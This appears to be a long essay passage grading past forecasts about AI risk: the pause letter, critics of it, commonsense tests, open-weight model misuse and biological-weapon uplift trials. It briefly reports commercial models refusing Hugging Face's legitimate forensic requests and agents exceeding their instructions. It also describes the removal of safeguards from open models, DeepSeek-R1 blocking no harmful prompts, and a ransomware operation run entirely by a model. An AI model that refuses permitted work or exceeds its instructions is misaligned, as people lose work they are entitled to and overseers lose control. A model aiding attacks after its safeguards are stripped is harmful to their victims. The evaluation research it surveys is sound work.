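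The rest of the letter consists of demands. The signatories wanted developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, publicly and verifiably, and governments to impose a moratorium if developers refused. During the pause, companies and independent experts would write shared safety rules strict enough to make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also wanted regulators, liability for harm and public money for safety research. These demands may have been wise or foolish, but events can't confirm them as they could a prediction. The pause never took place, so nobody knows what it would have achieved.

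The Future of Life Institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the pause would not cover AI research in general or products already on the market, so OpenAI could have complied and kept selling GPT-4. OpenAI's forecasters had considered a different measure, delaying the release of a model it had already trained.

Bowman's survey of the evidence largely supports the claim about understanding and control. He found no reliable way to steer language models and no technique for identifying the knowledge or goals behind an answer. The claim about prediction needs a qualification, because OpenAI had accurately forecast one overall measure of GPT-4's performance, though not its particular skills, from small models that together used about 0.1% of its computing resources.

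Worry about catastrophe also extended beyond people who signed open letters. Bowman cites a 2022 survey in which 36% of 480 language researchers thought it plausible that AI could cause a disaster this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The figure measures opinion, and many of those researchers may have thought such a disaster possible but very unlikely.

### The reply from Narayanan and Kapoor

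In *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* (2023), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, agreed that misinformation, jobs and safety were among the main risks of AI. But they objected that the open letter calling for a pause described speculative versions of these risks and ignored the versions already hurting people.

They thought careless use was a bigger source of misinformation than propaganda, because propagandists find it harder to distribute falsehoods than to write them. They mentioned the news site CNET, which had used an automated tool to draft 77 articles of financial advice and later found errors in 41. On work, they worried less about the end of all jobs than about companies using artists' pictures without paying them, and about the workers who filtered toxic text for ChatGPT for less than $2 an hour. They also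 pointed to security risks rather than a loss of control over civilization. Users had already made chatbots leak confidential details, and an attacker might do more harm through an assistant connected to someone's email.

They were right about propaganda, because most of the campaigns found since have had few readers. They were also right that people would rely on false answers. It is harder to say whether carelessness has done more damage than deliberate deception, because nobody has measured both.

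They also argued that containment was hopeless, because a model in GPT-3's class already ran on a 2020 MacBook Air. This is a good argument against trying to keep old abilities from spreading, but a weaker one against the letter, which was about training systems more powerful than GPT-4, something nobody could do on a laptop.

Their charge that the letter distracted from present harms can't be scored, because we don't know how much attention those harms would have received without it. Even if the letter was a distraction, its warnings could still be true. In a tweet quoted by Techdirt, Narayanan went further and accused people of having "strategically deployed" long-term concerns to divert attention. That accusation fits some signatories badly. Gary Marcus, for example, had spent the previous months warning about misinformation and the first death linked to a chatbot. The letter's first reference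 is "Stochastic Parrots", a paper about present harms, although its lead author, Emily Bender, criticized the letter for hype.

In May, Narayanan returned to the subject in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023), written with the philosopher Seth Lazar and Jeremy Howard, who had estimated the cost of copying GPT-2. They argued from the history of technology that the greatest risks come from the people who control the technology. This is compatible with the concern in the letter about a race between companies, because the people who run those companies control the technology.

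| Speaker | Claim | GPT-4 | Later models | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The model probably cannot yet copy itself and gather resources | Borne out | Cannot be scored | No one has reported GPT-4 doing it, and "yet" set no date |
| OpenAI | Dependence may keep people from learning | Partly borne out | Cannot be scored | In Turkey one design of chatbot lowered exam scores and another mostly did not |
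| Letter | AI is becoming human-competitive at general tasks | Partly borne out | Borne out | GPT-4 did well on exams but less well at real work; its successors do well at both, though not reliably |
| Letter | Makers cannot understand, predict or reliably control their systems | Partly borne out | Partly borne out | They can forecast average performance, but agents still exceeded their instructions in 2026 |
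| Narayanan and Kapoor | Distribution is the hard part of disinformation | Borne out | Borne out | Most known campaigns reached few people |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | The letter depicts AI as much more powerful than it is | Partly borne out | Not borne out | OpenAI itself said GPT-4 fell short of people in many real situations, but later models have overtaken the objection |

### Grape juice and bathing suits

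If language models cannot reason or plan, many of the dangers in the letter are far off. The best-known evidence for doubting these abilities came in August 2020, when Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, tested GPT-3. They thought people would be wrong to trust it, but did not conclude that it was harmless.

Marcus and Davis (2020), in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, gave GPT-3 the beginnings of short stories about everyday life to continue. In one, a thirsty person with a cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 added, "You are now dead." In another, GPT-3 had a lawyer with a stained suit go to court in a bathing suit. It also had someone cut a door in half with a table saw to get a table through the doorway. Marcus and Davis concluded that such systems learn how words go together but nothing about the world, and that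 more data would make them more fluent but not trustworthy.

*Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) gives the full results of 157 tests, with 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. Marcus and Davis called these totals "essentially meaningless", because they had written the questions to be hard and had thrown out those that a game running on GPT-3 answered sensibly. The tests show that GPT-3 could fail at everyday reasoning, but they can't be used to estimate how often it did.

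The blogger Scott Alexander thought larger models would fix such errors. In *My Bet* (Alexander, 2022), he gave a newer version of GPT-3 some questions that Marcus had used against GPT-2, along with similar ones of his own in case OpenAI had trained the model on the originals. He also retried six of the questions that GPT-3 had failed in 2020. The newer version got four right and one wrong, and one answer was debatable.

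Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, objected that retesting only a model's failures can reveal improvement but never decline. For example, an unimproved model that answers each question correctly half the time will get at least four of six old failures right about 34% of the time. Davis and Marcus therefore reran their whole set of 80 questions, excluding duplicates, and the model succeeded on 50%, up from 45% in 2020. The new version gave fewer bizarre answers, but it now said that six frogs on a log became five after two left and three joined, a sum the old version had got right.

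The evidence available in June 2022 supported Davis and Marcus's side of the argument. That changed soon after GPT-4 came out, when a user gave it 15 of Marcus's old questions and it answered all of them correctly. The questions had been online for some time with explanations of what GPT-3 got wrong, so they may have been in GPT-4's training data.

Davis's own later tests are less open to that objection. In August 2023 he and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson tested GPT-4, with added tools for calculation, on mathematics and science problems, including the conceptual questions in Davis and Aaronson (2023), *"Calculation-Free" Science Problems*. In October 2024, according to his *Reports on Informal Experiments*, Davis gave the same problems to o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. Davis, a careful critic of the technology, found it "very much stronger",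 as excerpted in Marcus's newsletter.

Standard tests of common sense have also become much easier for models. CommonsenseQA asks multiple-choice questions about everyday life, and HellaSwag asks for the most plausible ending to a short description. *General Decision Models* (October 2026) reports scores of 91% on CommonsenseQA and 93.5% on HellaSwag for a model with 27 billion parameters. Each test had 200 questions, so the margin of error is about four points. GPT-3 was more than six times as large, so size alone cannot explain the progress, although Alexander's bet might suggest that it does. Marcus and Davis had asked models to write an ending, which is harder than choosing one.

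### Mathematics and programming by late 2026

AI has advanced much further than common-sense quizzes suggest. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a November paper by Google researchers, begins with recent achievements. A Google model reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 finals of the ICPC, the leading programming contest for university teams. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems there, while the best human team solved 11. In mathematics, AI contributed to computer-checked progress in 2026 on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Kelly and colleagues also cite a reported formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

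Marcus and Davis had compared GPT-3's method to cutting and pasting text it had seen. That method can't produce progress on an unsolved problem, because there is no earlier solution to paste. By 2023 Bowman could already cite evidence against the idea that such systems learn only about words. Researchers had found that a model trained on written descriptions of moves in a board game, without being shown a board, formed an internal record of the position after each turn.

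Whether these abilities count as understanding has little bearing on danger, because a model that can plan a break-in is dangerous either way.

### What the skeptics got right

The complaint that GPT-3 was unreliable has outlasted all the others. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Marcus reported that it still struggled to follow the rules of chess and to understand pictures. Davis and Marcus have since repeated the broader complaint in *AI still lacks "common" sense, 70 years later*.

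Kelly and colleagues measured the problem by collecting questions that are easy for people but that at least one recent model had got wrong. The 544 questions form 136 groups of four close variants. The researchers gave each question to 18 models six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. But on average, they gave 16 correct answers in a row, four for each variant, for only 85.8% of the groups.

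If errors were scattered at random, a model that is right 97% of the time would give 16 correct answers in a row about 61% of the time. The actual figure is higher, which means the errors cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, 73% of wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did with text.

One of the published examples is a question about the color of the third letter in each word on a neon sign. In March 2023 Marcus had doubted that anyone could make a system safe if it "cannot understand the word 'third'". He was exaggerating, since GPT-4 could pick the third item from a list, but several companies' models still get the neon sign question wrong.

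Four human raters tried one question from each group and were right 90.8% of the time, less often than the best models on a single try. Even this human score is a little inflated, because the researchers kept only questions that at least three of the four raters solved. They did not ask anyone to answer 16 times, so nobody knows whether people would beat 85.8%.

| Speaker | Claim | Grade | Reason |
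|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus and Davis, 2020 | GPT-3 fails at everyday reasoning | Borne out; scale cannot be scored | It failed many tests, but they had chosen hard ones |
| Marcus and Davis, 2020 | More data will not produce trustworthy intelligence | Partly borne out | Models improved enormously, with better training as well as more data, and still make elementary mistakes |
| Marcus and Davis, 2020 | Such systems learn only about words | Not borne out for later models | They have helped with unsolved mathematics and can keep track of positions in games |
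| Marcus, 2023 | GPT-4 cannot understand "third" | Partly borne out | It failed with letters and managed with lists |

### Abilities that nobody had found yet

Marcus and Davis noticed in 2020 that GPT-3 answered the grape juice question correctly when they reworded it as a choice between a safe and a dangerous mixture. They took little comfort in this, because users can't know in advance which wording will work. Bowman instead concluded from such cases that a failure is weak evidence that a model lacks the skill. He called the record of recognizing a model's abilities before release "spotty", and said no known test could rule out surprises.

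Jack Clark, who had moved from OpenAI to its rival Anthropic, made a similar point on March 22, 2023, the date on the open letter. Willison quotes him as saying that neither OpenAI nor its partners had "a clue as to the true extent" of what GPT-4 could do, and that the full range of plausible misuses was therefore unknown. This was borne out in at least one respect, as Bowman reports that GPT-4 had already beaten, on one measure, what professional forecasters in 2021 expected of the best models in 2025.

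Both lessons are sound, but they apply to different dangers. Someone who relies on a model without checking it needs every answer to be right, so the relevant figure is 85.8%. A criminal who can recognize a good answer can keep asking until the model gives one. In Kelly and colleagues' test, the five best models were right at least once in 16 tries for every group of questions. The absurd answers that skeptics collected were therefore good evidence that people would come to harm by trusting language models, but they did little to show that nobody could do much harm with them.

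## Llama and DeepSeek: warnings about downloadable models

If someone asks ChatGPT the same forbidden question sixteen times, OpenAI can notice and close the account. When the model runs on that person's own computer, nobody else sees the questions. Users can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards. If the model proves more dangerous than expected, its developer cannot recall the copies people already have, whereas the developer of a closed model can withdraw it.

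Releasing a downloadable model with dangerous abilities creates a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests models. Anyone judging such a model has to consider what people unknown to its maker could do with it, without safeguards, for years. Bengio and colleagues add that attackers may study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

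The largest models need expensive hardware and expert staff, which for now limits their misuse mainly to well-resourced groups, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). Openness also has benefits, since a hospital can run a downloaded model without sending patients' records to another company, and researchers can inspect how the model works.

### LLaMA and the senators' letter

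Meta, which owns Facebook, announced a model called LLaMA in February 2023 and let approved researchers download it. Within days, somebody posted the full model on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (2023) wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on June 6, more than three months after the announcement, so their letter counts as a later judgment.

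The senators feared that people would use LLaMA for spam, fraud, malware, privacy violations, harassment and obscene material involving children. When asked to write a note "pretending to be someone's son asking for money", ChatGPT refused and LLaMA complied. They also complained that Meta seemed to have released the model without any meaningful assessment of the risks.

They conceded that openness helps outsiders find and fix faults and keeps a few companies from dominating AI. They also acknowledged that people had already misused ChatGPT, a closed model, for malware, phishing and fraud. This weakens the letter, because much of its list did not depend on downloadable weights. Their better argument was that a company can respond to abuse of a closed model, whereas open models "will always be available to bad actors". That is true of LLaMA, but by 2026 criminals have little reason to want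 it, since they can download far better models. Permanent availability therefore matters most for a model that is already dangerous when it is released.

Zuckerberg declined to comment but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science, according to VentureBeat. Two weeks later Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, told Congress that the United States might not lead in AI without open-source software such as PyTorch. But PyTorch is a programming tool, so its success is only indirect evidence in favor of publishing trained models.

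Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, called the growing secrecy of Google and OpenAI a "huge mistake" in an interview quoted in the Linux Foundation's *Are Open AI Models Safe?* That September, he argued to a Senate committee for sharing trained models, according to NYU's *Testimony at the U.S. Senate*. The Decoder reported that he later warned that regulating open AI could leave a few companies in control, which he considered the most dangerous outcome. These arguments concern what society gains from openness, so they could all be right even if criminals used LLaMA as the senators feared.

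### DeepSeek-R1 and the missing refusals

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. On February 5, *ChinaTalk* published an interview about it with Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic (Schneider 2025). Anthropic tests whether models will give information about biological weapons that is hard to find on Google or in textbooks. Amodei said DeepSeek's model had done worse on these tests than basically any other, with "absolutely no blocks whatsoever".

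He added that he did not think "today's models are literally dangerous in this way", but that models might become so later in 2025 or in 2026. He was therefore warning about DeepSeek's precautions while reassuring listeners about the immediate danger. In the same interview he said that the difference between open and closed models was somewhat overblown, and that a model's power mattered most.

Amodei did not say which DeepSeek model Anthropic had tested or how, according to All Global News' *Anthropic CEO Criticizes DeepSeek's Bioweapons Data Safety Test Performance*. He ran a competitor and wanted tighter limits on chip exports to China. One Chinese commentator, translated in ChinaTalk's *China on Dario, DeepSeeking Truth, Ali + DeepSeek, and a Procurement IP Manifesto*, warned against using "AI safety" as a shield for technological hegemony. But researchers at the networking company Cisco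 got a similar result with R1, which failed to block any of their harmful prompts, though their tests did not cover biological weapons.

Even if R1 had refused every harmful request, testers would have learned little about its danger, because a determined user could have removed the refusals. Refusals do stop casual users who don't modify the model, but to judge the worst case, testers have to measure what the model can do without refusals.

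### OpenAI attacks its own model

OpenAI tried to do this in August 2025 before publishing gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions: whether an attacker could train the model to reach the level OpenAI calls "High" in biology, chemistry or hacking, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology. In biology, "High" means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

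*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers tested gpt-oss. They played an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, who could alter the model but not build one like it from scratch. They made versions that almost never refused requests and trained them further in biology or hacking.

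In OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered model beat o3, a closed OpenAI model below the "High" level, by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. It fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. Another open-weight model already matched or nearly matched the unaltered gpt-oss on most tests. Extra training barely improved hacking performance. Every model OpenAI tested on simulated networks scored zero without hints.

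OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little risk and went ahead. If anything, the comparison with other open models overstated gpt-oss's relative danger, because the researchers did not give those models the same extra training. The comparison with the "High" threshold was less reliable. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their training data were limited and their tools simple, so a better-equipped attacker might make the model more capable than they did.

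They also warned against judging each release only by what it adds. If the danger level is 30 points above today's best open model and each release adds 3 points, ten releases will reach it, even though each company can truthfully say that its contribution was small.

### The senators' example, step by step

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) had already proposed a fuller method for judging such releases, with six steps for finding out how much an open model adds to a particular kind of misuse. Its 25 authors included employees of Meta and Hugging Face, as well as Narayanan, who had criticized the open letter on pausing AI. The senators' example of the son who needs money is a case of fraud, and the steps apply to it as follows.

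1. **Identify the threat.** A swindler emails parents in the name of a son or daughter and asks for money. The senators mention spammers and cybercriminals but not their skill or budget, which affect what a model can add.
2. **Estimate the risk without open models.** Swindlers wrote such messages long before 2023. The letter gives no figures for their takings, so there is nothing to measure an increase against.
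3. **List existing defenses.** Email services filter suspicious messages, fraud is illegal, and a parent can phone the child.
4. **Look for added risk.** Filters can catch a phishing email whether a person or a model wrote it. ChatGPT could also help with the writing. It refused the senators' request, which openly mentioned pretending, but an honest son might want help with the same note.
5. **Ask how easily defenses could improve.** Email services can use language models in their own filters. Private messaging apps are harder to protect.
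6. **State the assumptions.** This analysis assumes that filters keep pace and that the model only writes. A model that could hold long conversations with thousands of parents would replace much more of the swindler's work.

The fourth step depends heavily on what LLaMA is compared with. Suppose a swindler sends 1,000 emails, filters stop 950, and one in 50 of the remaining recipients pays, which makes one victim. If LLaMA lets the swindler send 3,000 emails in the same time, there will be three victims, two more than without any model. But if the swindler could have sent 2,500 with ChatGPT, making 2.5 victims on average, LLaMA adds only half a victim.

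The senators therefore described a real threat without showing that LLaMA made it much worse. Kapoor and colleagues found similar gaps in six of the seven misuse studies they examined, though they stressed that an incomplete study could still be right. They did find considerable added risk in one area, fake sexual images of real people, because open image models run on ordinary devices and users can adapt them to a particular victim. They judged the added risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, but they assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders, and the models of 2026 have put that assumption in doubt.

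Kapoor and colleagues start from a world without open models, so their method can detect the gradual build-up that worried OpenAI. They can't use it to weigh risks against benefits or to anticipate unfamiliar harms. Hugging Face benefited from an open model in July 2026 while investigating a break-in to its systems. According to the security company F5, commercial models refused its legitimate requests for forensic help, so it analyzed the logs on its own computers with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model.

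### What investigators have traced

The clearest harm from open weights has come from image models. Modified versions of these models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. The senators had cited an open image model as a precedent, and they were right about that technology, but this doesn't show that open language models have done comparable damage.

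The best-documented misuse of an open language model is by CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, reported that the network was "likely" writing articles with two versions of Meta's later model Llama 3 that had their safeguards removed. CopyCop ran its models on its own computers. Propaganda was not among the abuses the senators named.

Even here, the identification is only probable. A company that runs a closed model can search its records for a suspect's requests, but an outsider who has only the text usually cannot tell which model wrote it. Makers of closed models can also add hidden labels to their output, while users of open models can remove such labels. Operators also learn to hide their use of AI, and Recorded Future (2024) had already found fewer traces of it in CopyCop's work. No published figure shows how often investigators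 identify the model, and the few known cases suggest that they seldom do.

In January 2026, *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn* (Vicens) reported that researchers had found thousands of servers running open models outside the big companies' controls, and that hundreds of the copies had no safeguards. Hackers could take over such computers, but the researchers did not count attacks, so the finding shows an opportunity for crime rather than how much occurred.

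When investigators do know which model was used, it is often a closed one. In June 2026 Lawfare described a hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. It reported that open models were speeding up the work of experts but could not run whole campaigns on request. The security company CrowdStrike found that criminal forums mentioned ChatGPT far more than any other model, according to Transmit Security. Mentions are a poor measure of use, since ChatGPT is also the most famous model. Google found stronger evidence that some products sold to criminals as private, custom-built models were really disguised commercial services.

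*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) reviews abuse reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and finds that attackers mostly use models to speed up familiar work. Like OpenAI's reports on propaganda, these abuse reports largely miss people who run private copies of models. The review also identifies JadePuffer, in July 2026, as the first documented ransomware operation that a language model carried out entirely by itself. JadePuffer is evidence about open weights only if investigators can establish which model was used.

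### Little harm traced, or little harm done

Defenders of open models can point out that people have been downloading capable ones since 2023 and that investigators have traced little harm to them. Critics reply that private use leaves no logs, which is a serious objection because missing records can distort comparisons with closed models. For example, if criminals ran 50 campaigns with open models and 50 with closed ones, investigators might identify the model in 20 of the closed cases, thanks to company records, but in only one of the open cases. Closed models would then appear to cause twenty times as much crime, even though the true numbers were equal.

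Severe attacks, like large propaganda campaigns, are visible even when nobody knows which model the attackers used. If stripped-down copies of the models of 2023 to 2025 had made severe attacks easy, those attacks should have become conspicuously more common, and critics have not shown that they did. This favors the people who expected those models to do limited damage. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary fraud, where an increase of a few percent could go unnoticed, and we can infer little from it about the more capable models of 2026.

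| Speaker | Claim | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal and Hawley (later) | Criminals may adopt LLaMA for spam, fraud and malware | Cannot be scored | "Easy to imagine" fits either outcome, and investigators rarely identify the model |
| Blumenthal and Hawley (later) | Open models will always be available to criminals | Borne out so far | Nobody can recall the copies |
| LeCun (later) | Regulating open AI could leave a few companies in control | Cannot be scored | "Could" fits either outcome, and open models have stayed widely available |
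| Amodei | DeepSeek's model did not block information on biological weapons | Partly borne out | Cisco found no blocks on other harmful requests, but Amodei gave no details of Anthropic's test |
| Amodei | The models of early 2025 were not yet dangerous in this way | Cannot be scored | A lack of known attacks is weak evidence about so rare an event |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss adds little to what open models can do | Borne out on ability; harm cannot be scored | Rivals came close on most tests, but private use leaves no record |
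| OpenAI | Small steps could add up to dangerous open models | Partly borne out | Within a year an open model could attack weakly defended networks in a test |

Amodei's forecast cannot be scored either, because he said only that models might become dangerous in 2025 or 2026. The tests described in the next section give some evidence of how close models came to being dangerous.

### How far behind open models are

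*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared open and closed models on a general index of ability. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. At release, Llama 3.1 had been 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 days and Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days, so the lag shows no steady trend. Companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

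Other measures give longer lags. In May, CAISI (2026), the US government's center for testing AI, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. AISI found in July that the best open models trailed by four to seven months in hacking, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar figure for a newer model, GLM-5.3. The lag is the time defenders have to repair their systems before anyone can download a model with comparable hacking ability.

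AISI also measures how far a model gets in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models, according to TechInformed. British and American testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended companies by itself if somebody directed it to and gave it a way in. The simulation had no human defenders.

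Open models are also cheaper to run. AISI estimated that one long attempt at such an attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 71 attempts with DeepSeek V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus, though the DeepSeek model got less far on average.

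## Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent (2025): help with biological weapons

In February 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that language models were not yet dangerous as a source of help with biological weapons. Within six months, Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a model under extra safeguards because they could no longer rule out that danger. By December 2026 there was no public record of a successful biological attack involving a language model, so most of the scoring depends on tests, laboratory trials and a few accounts of suspicious users.

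### Warnings from 2023 to 2025

In its system card for GPT-4, published in March 2023, OpenAI warned that the model could save time for people without scientific training by producing information that was public but hard to find. But it said that access to GPT-4 alone was not enough to produce a weapon.

Amodei was the first of the two companies' leaders to say when the danger might arrive. On July 25, 2023, two weeks after Anthropic released Claude 2, he told a Senate subcommittee about a six-month study with biosecurity specialists. In the study, the models of 2023 supplied some of the knowledge that weapon makers can't find in textbooks or search engines, but unreliably. Amodei saw a "substantial risk" that in two to three years models would fill in all the missing pieces and let many more people carry out large-scale attacks. He was therefore describing July 2025 to July 2026.

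The same year, the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt asked ChatGPT for help assembling a pathogen that could cause mass casualties. He then put the unassembled components in test tubes, and a colleague took them to a White House meeting, according to Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*. The demonstration is weak evidence of what a novice could do, because Esvelt is an expert who could tell good answers from bad ones.

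Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025 (Crouse, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, 2025), under a stricter set of rules called AI Safety Level 3. These rules are meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make or obtain weapons of mass destruction and use them. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had begun preparing the rules before it had a model that needed them.

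Under these rules, a separate program checks requests and answers as they pass and blocks a narrow class of harmful content. Anthropic also pays people who find ways around the program, and protects the model's weights with more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave the computers that hold them. The safeguards target long, step-by-step help and don't try to block single facts that anyone can look up.

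OpenAI followed on July 17 with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer for its user. The company treated it as "High" in biology, its level for models that meaningfully help novices, but said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

### "Cannot rule out" and "will enable"

A company that says "We cannot rule out that this model helps novices" is describing what it knows about its model, which is different from claiming that people can use the model to make a weapon. Suppose Anthropic thought there was a 20% chance that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. It could truthfully say that it couldn't rule out the risk, but if it said "This model will enable novices to make a weapon", it would have an 80% chance of being wrong.

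The system card for Opus 4 says that Anthropic relied mainly on what it calls rule-out tests. If a model does badly on one, the company can be confident that the model is below the threshold. Proving that a model has crossed the threshold takes harder tests, which usually involve trials with people. Opus 4 did too well on the rule-out tests for Anthropic to be confident that it was below the threshold, though outside experts found its answers poor on some key steps.

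In one of Anthropic's trials, small groups had up to two days to write, but not carry out, a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored an average of 25%, and those with Opus 4 averaged 63%.

Anthropic's "cannot rule out" judgment carried some information, although such a claim is easy to defend because a company that tests badly can never rule anything out. Using the same process, Anthropic cleared Claude Sonnet 4, which it released alongside Opus 4, and ruled out the next level, substantial help to state weapons programs, for both models. Anthropic also said that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed the protections, and that it might remove them if further tests were reassuring.

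Some of this caution was lost when others reported it. TIME reported that evaluators had found the model "may be able to" assist novices, according to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critic's post from that week. That wording presents a failure to rule out this ability as a finding. In the same article, however, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said the company was not claiming to know that the model was risky.

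### Plans on paper

The first experiments came from MIT. In June 2023 Esvelt and colleagues described a class exercise in which students without scientific training questioned chatbots for an hour. The chatbots named four viruses with pandemic potential and gave advice on obtaining them. That autumn, Esvelt and a partly different group described a small hackathon with two versions of Meta's Llama 2, one with its safeguards removed. The version without safeguards gave some participants nearly all the key information they were looking for.

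Critics pointed out that neither exercise had a control group using only the internet, so neither could measure uplift.

Two studies published in January 2024 had control groups. RAND, an American research institute, asked teams of three to plan a biological attack, allowing each person up to 80 hours over seven weeks. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had a language model. Experts who scored the plans found no statistically significant difference between the two groups, and none of the plans was workable.

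OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Everyone had internet access, and half of each group also had GPT-4. On a ten-point scale of accuracy, biologists with GPT-4 averaged 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students with GPT-4 averaged 0.25 points higher. Neither gain was statistically significant. The biologists' gain was larger, although public concern was mostly about novices.

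These results support the modest claim in the GPT-4 system card. They provide little evidence about later models, and the samples were too small to rule out a moderate benefit.

### Models that outscore virologists

By spring 2025, models were doing much better on written questions. The Virology Capabilities Test, published in April by the nonprofit SecureBio and its partners, has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their own specialties. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the virologists.

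The experts' low average shows how hard the questions were. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which presents a language model released in November, notes that the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The test therefore measures relevant knowledge rather than the ability to carry out an attack. Beam took only the 107 questions that need no images, of the 279 in one version of the test. It ranked among the best models on them, while experts scored 21.1%.

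Novices can get much of this knowledge from language models. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), people without expertise answered biology questions and did computer-based tasks. On the virology test, those with language models scored 27.7% and those with only the internet scored 5.1%. The study describes novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate overall, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Overall accuracy was about 5% without models and just over 17% with them, a little more than three times as high.

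### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Before 2026, published trials of laboratory work with language models had ten participants or fewer, or tested only short tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial run by the nonprofit Active Site. An industry group founded by AI companies helped fund the trial but had no authority over its design.

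The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience in the relevant techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Opus 4 and o3, with the companies' safety filters turned off. Over 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025, both groups worked without instruction on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a virus that does not cause disease. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

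Four people with models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%).

Nine successes are too few to show that the models were useless. The models could have cut the success rate to a quarter, raised it 2.6 times, or had any effect in between, and the result would be compatible with it. If models had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but the work proved much harder than they expected.

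By other measures, models may have helped. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with models also finished that task about six days sooner on average, and more of them completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models raise success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. They decided on this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

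The trial may overstate what a real novice could do, since participants got a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to buy materials. It may also understate this, because a determined person could spend longer than eight weeks and learn to use the models better. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as a worst case.

### Why test scores did not carry over to the bench

Experts write the test questions in technical language that already identifies the problem. A novice with a failed experiment often doesn't know what to ask, and can't tell when the answer is wrong. In the trial, models frequently gave incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants who could use models ordered their first supplies sooner than those who couldn't, but were no more likely to order the right ones.

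Some laboratory skill is also hard to put into words. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because a video shows how to handle equipment and what healthy cells look like. About 40% of the people with models never uploaded a picture to them. Using models more did not predict success at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, the people with models came to see them as less useful, while those without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

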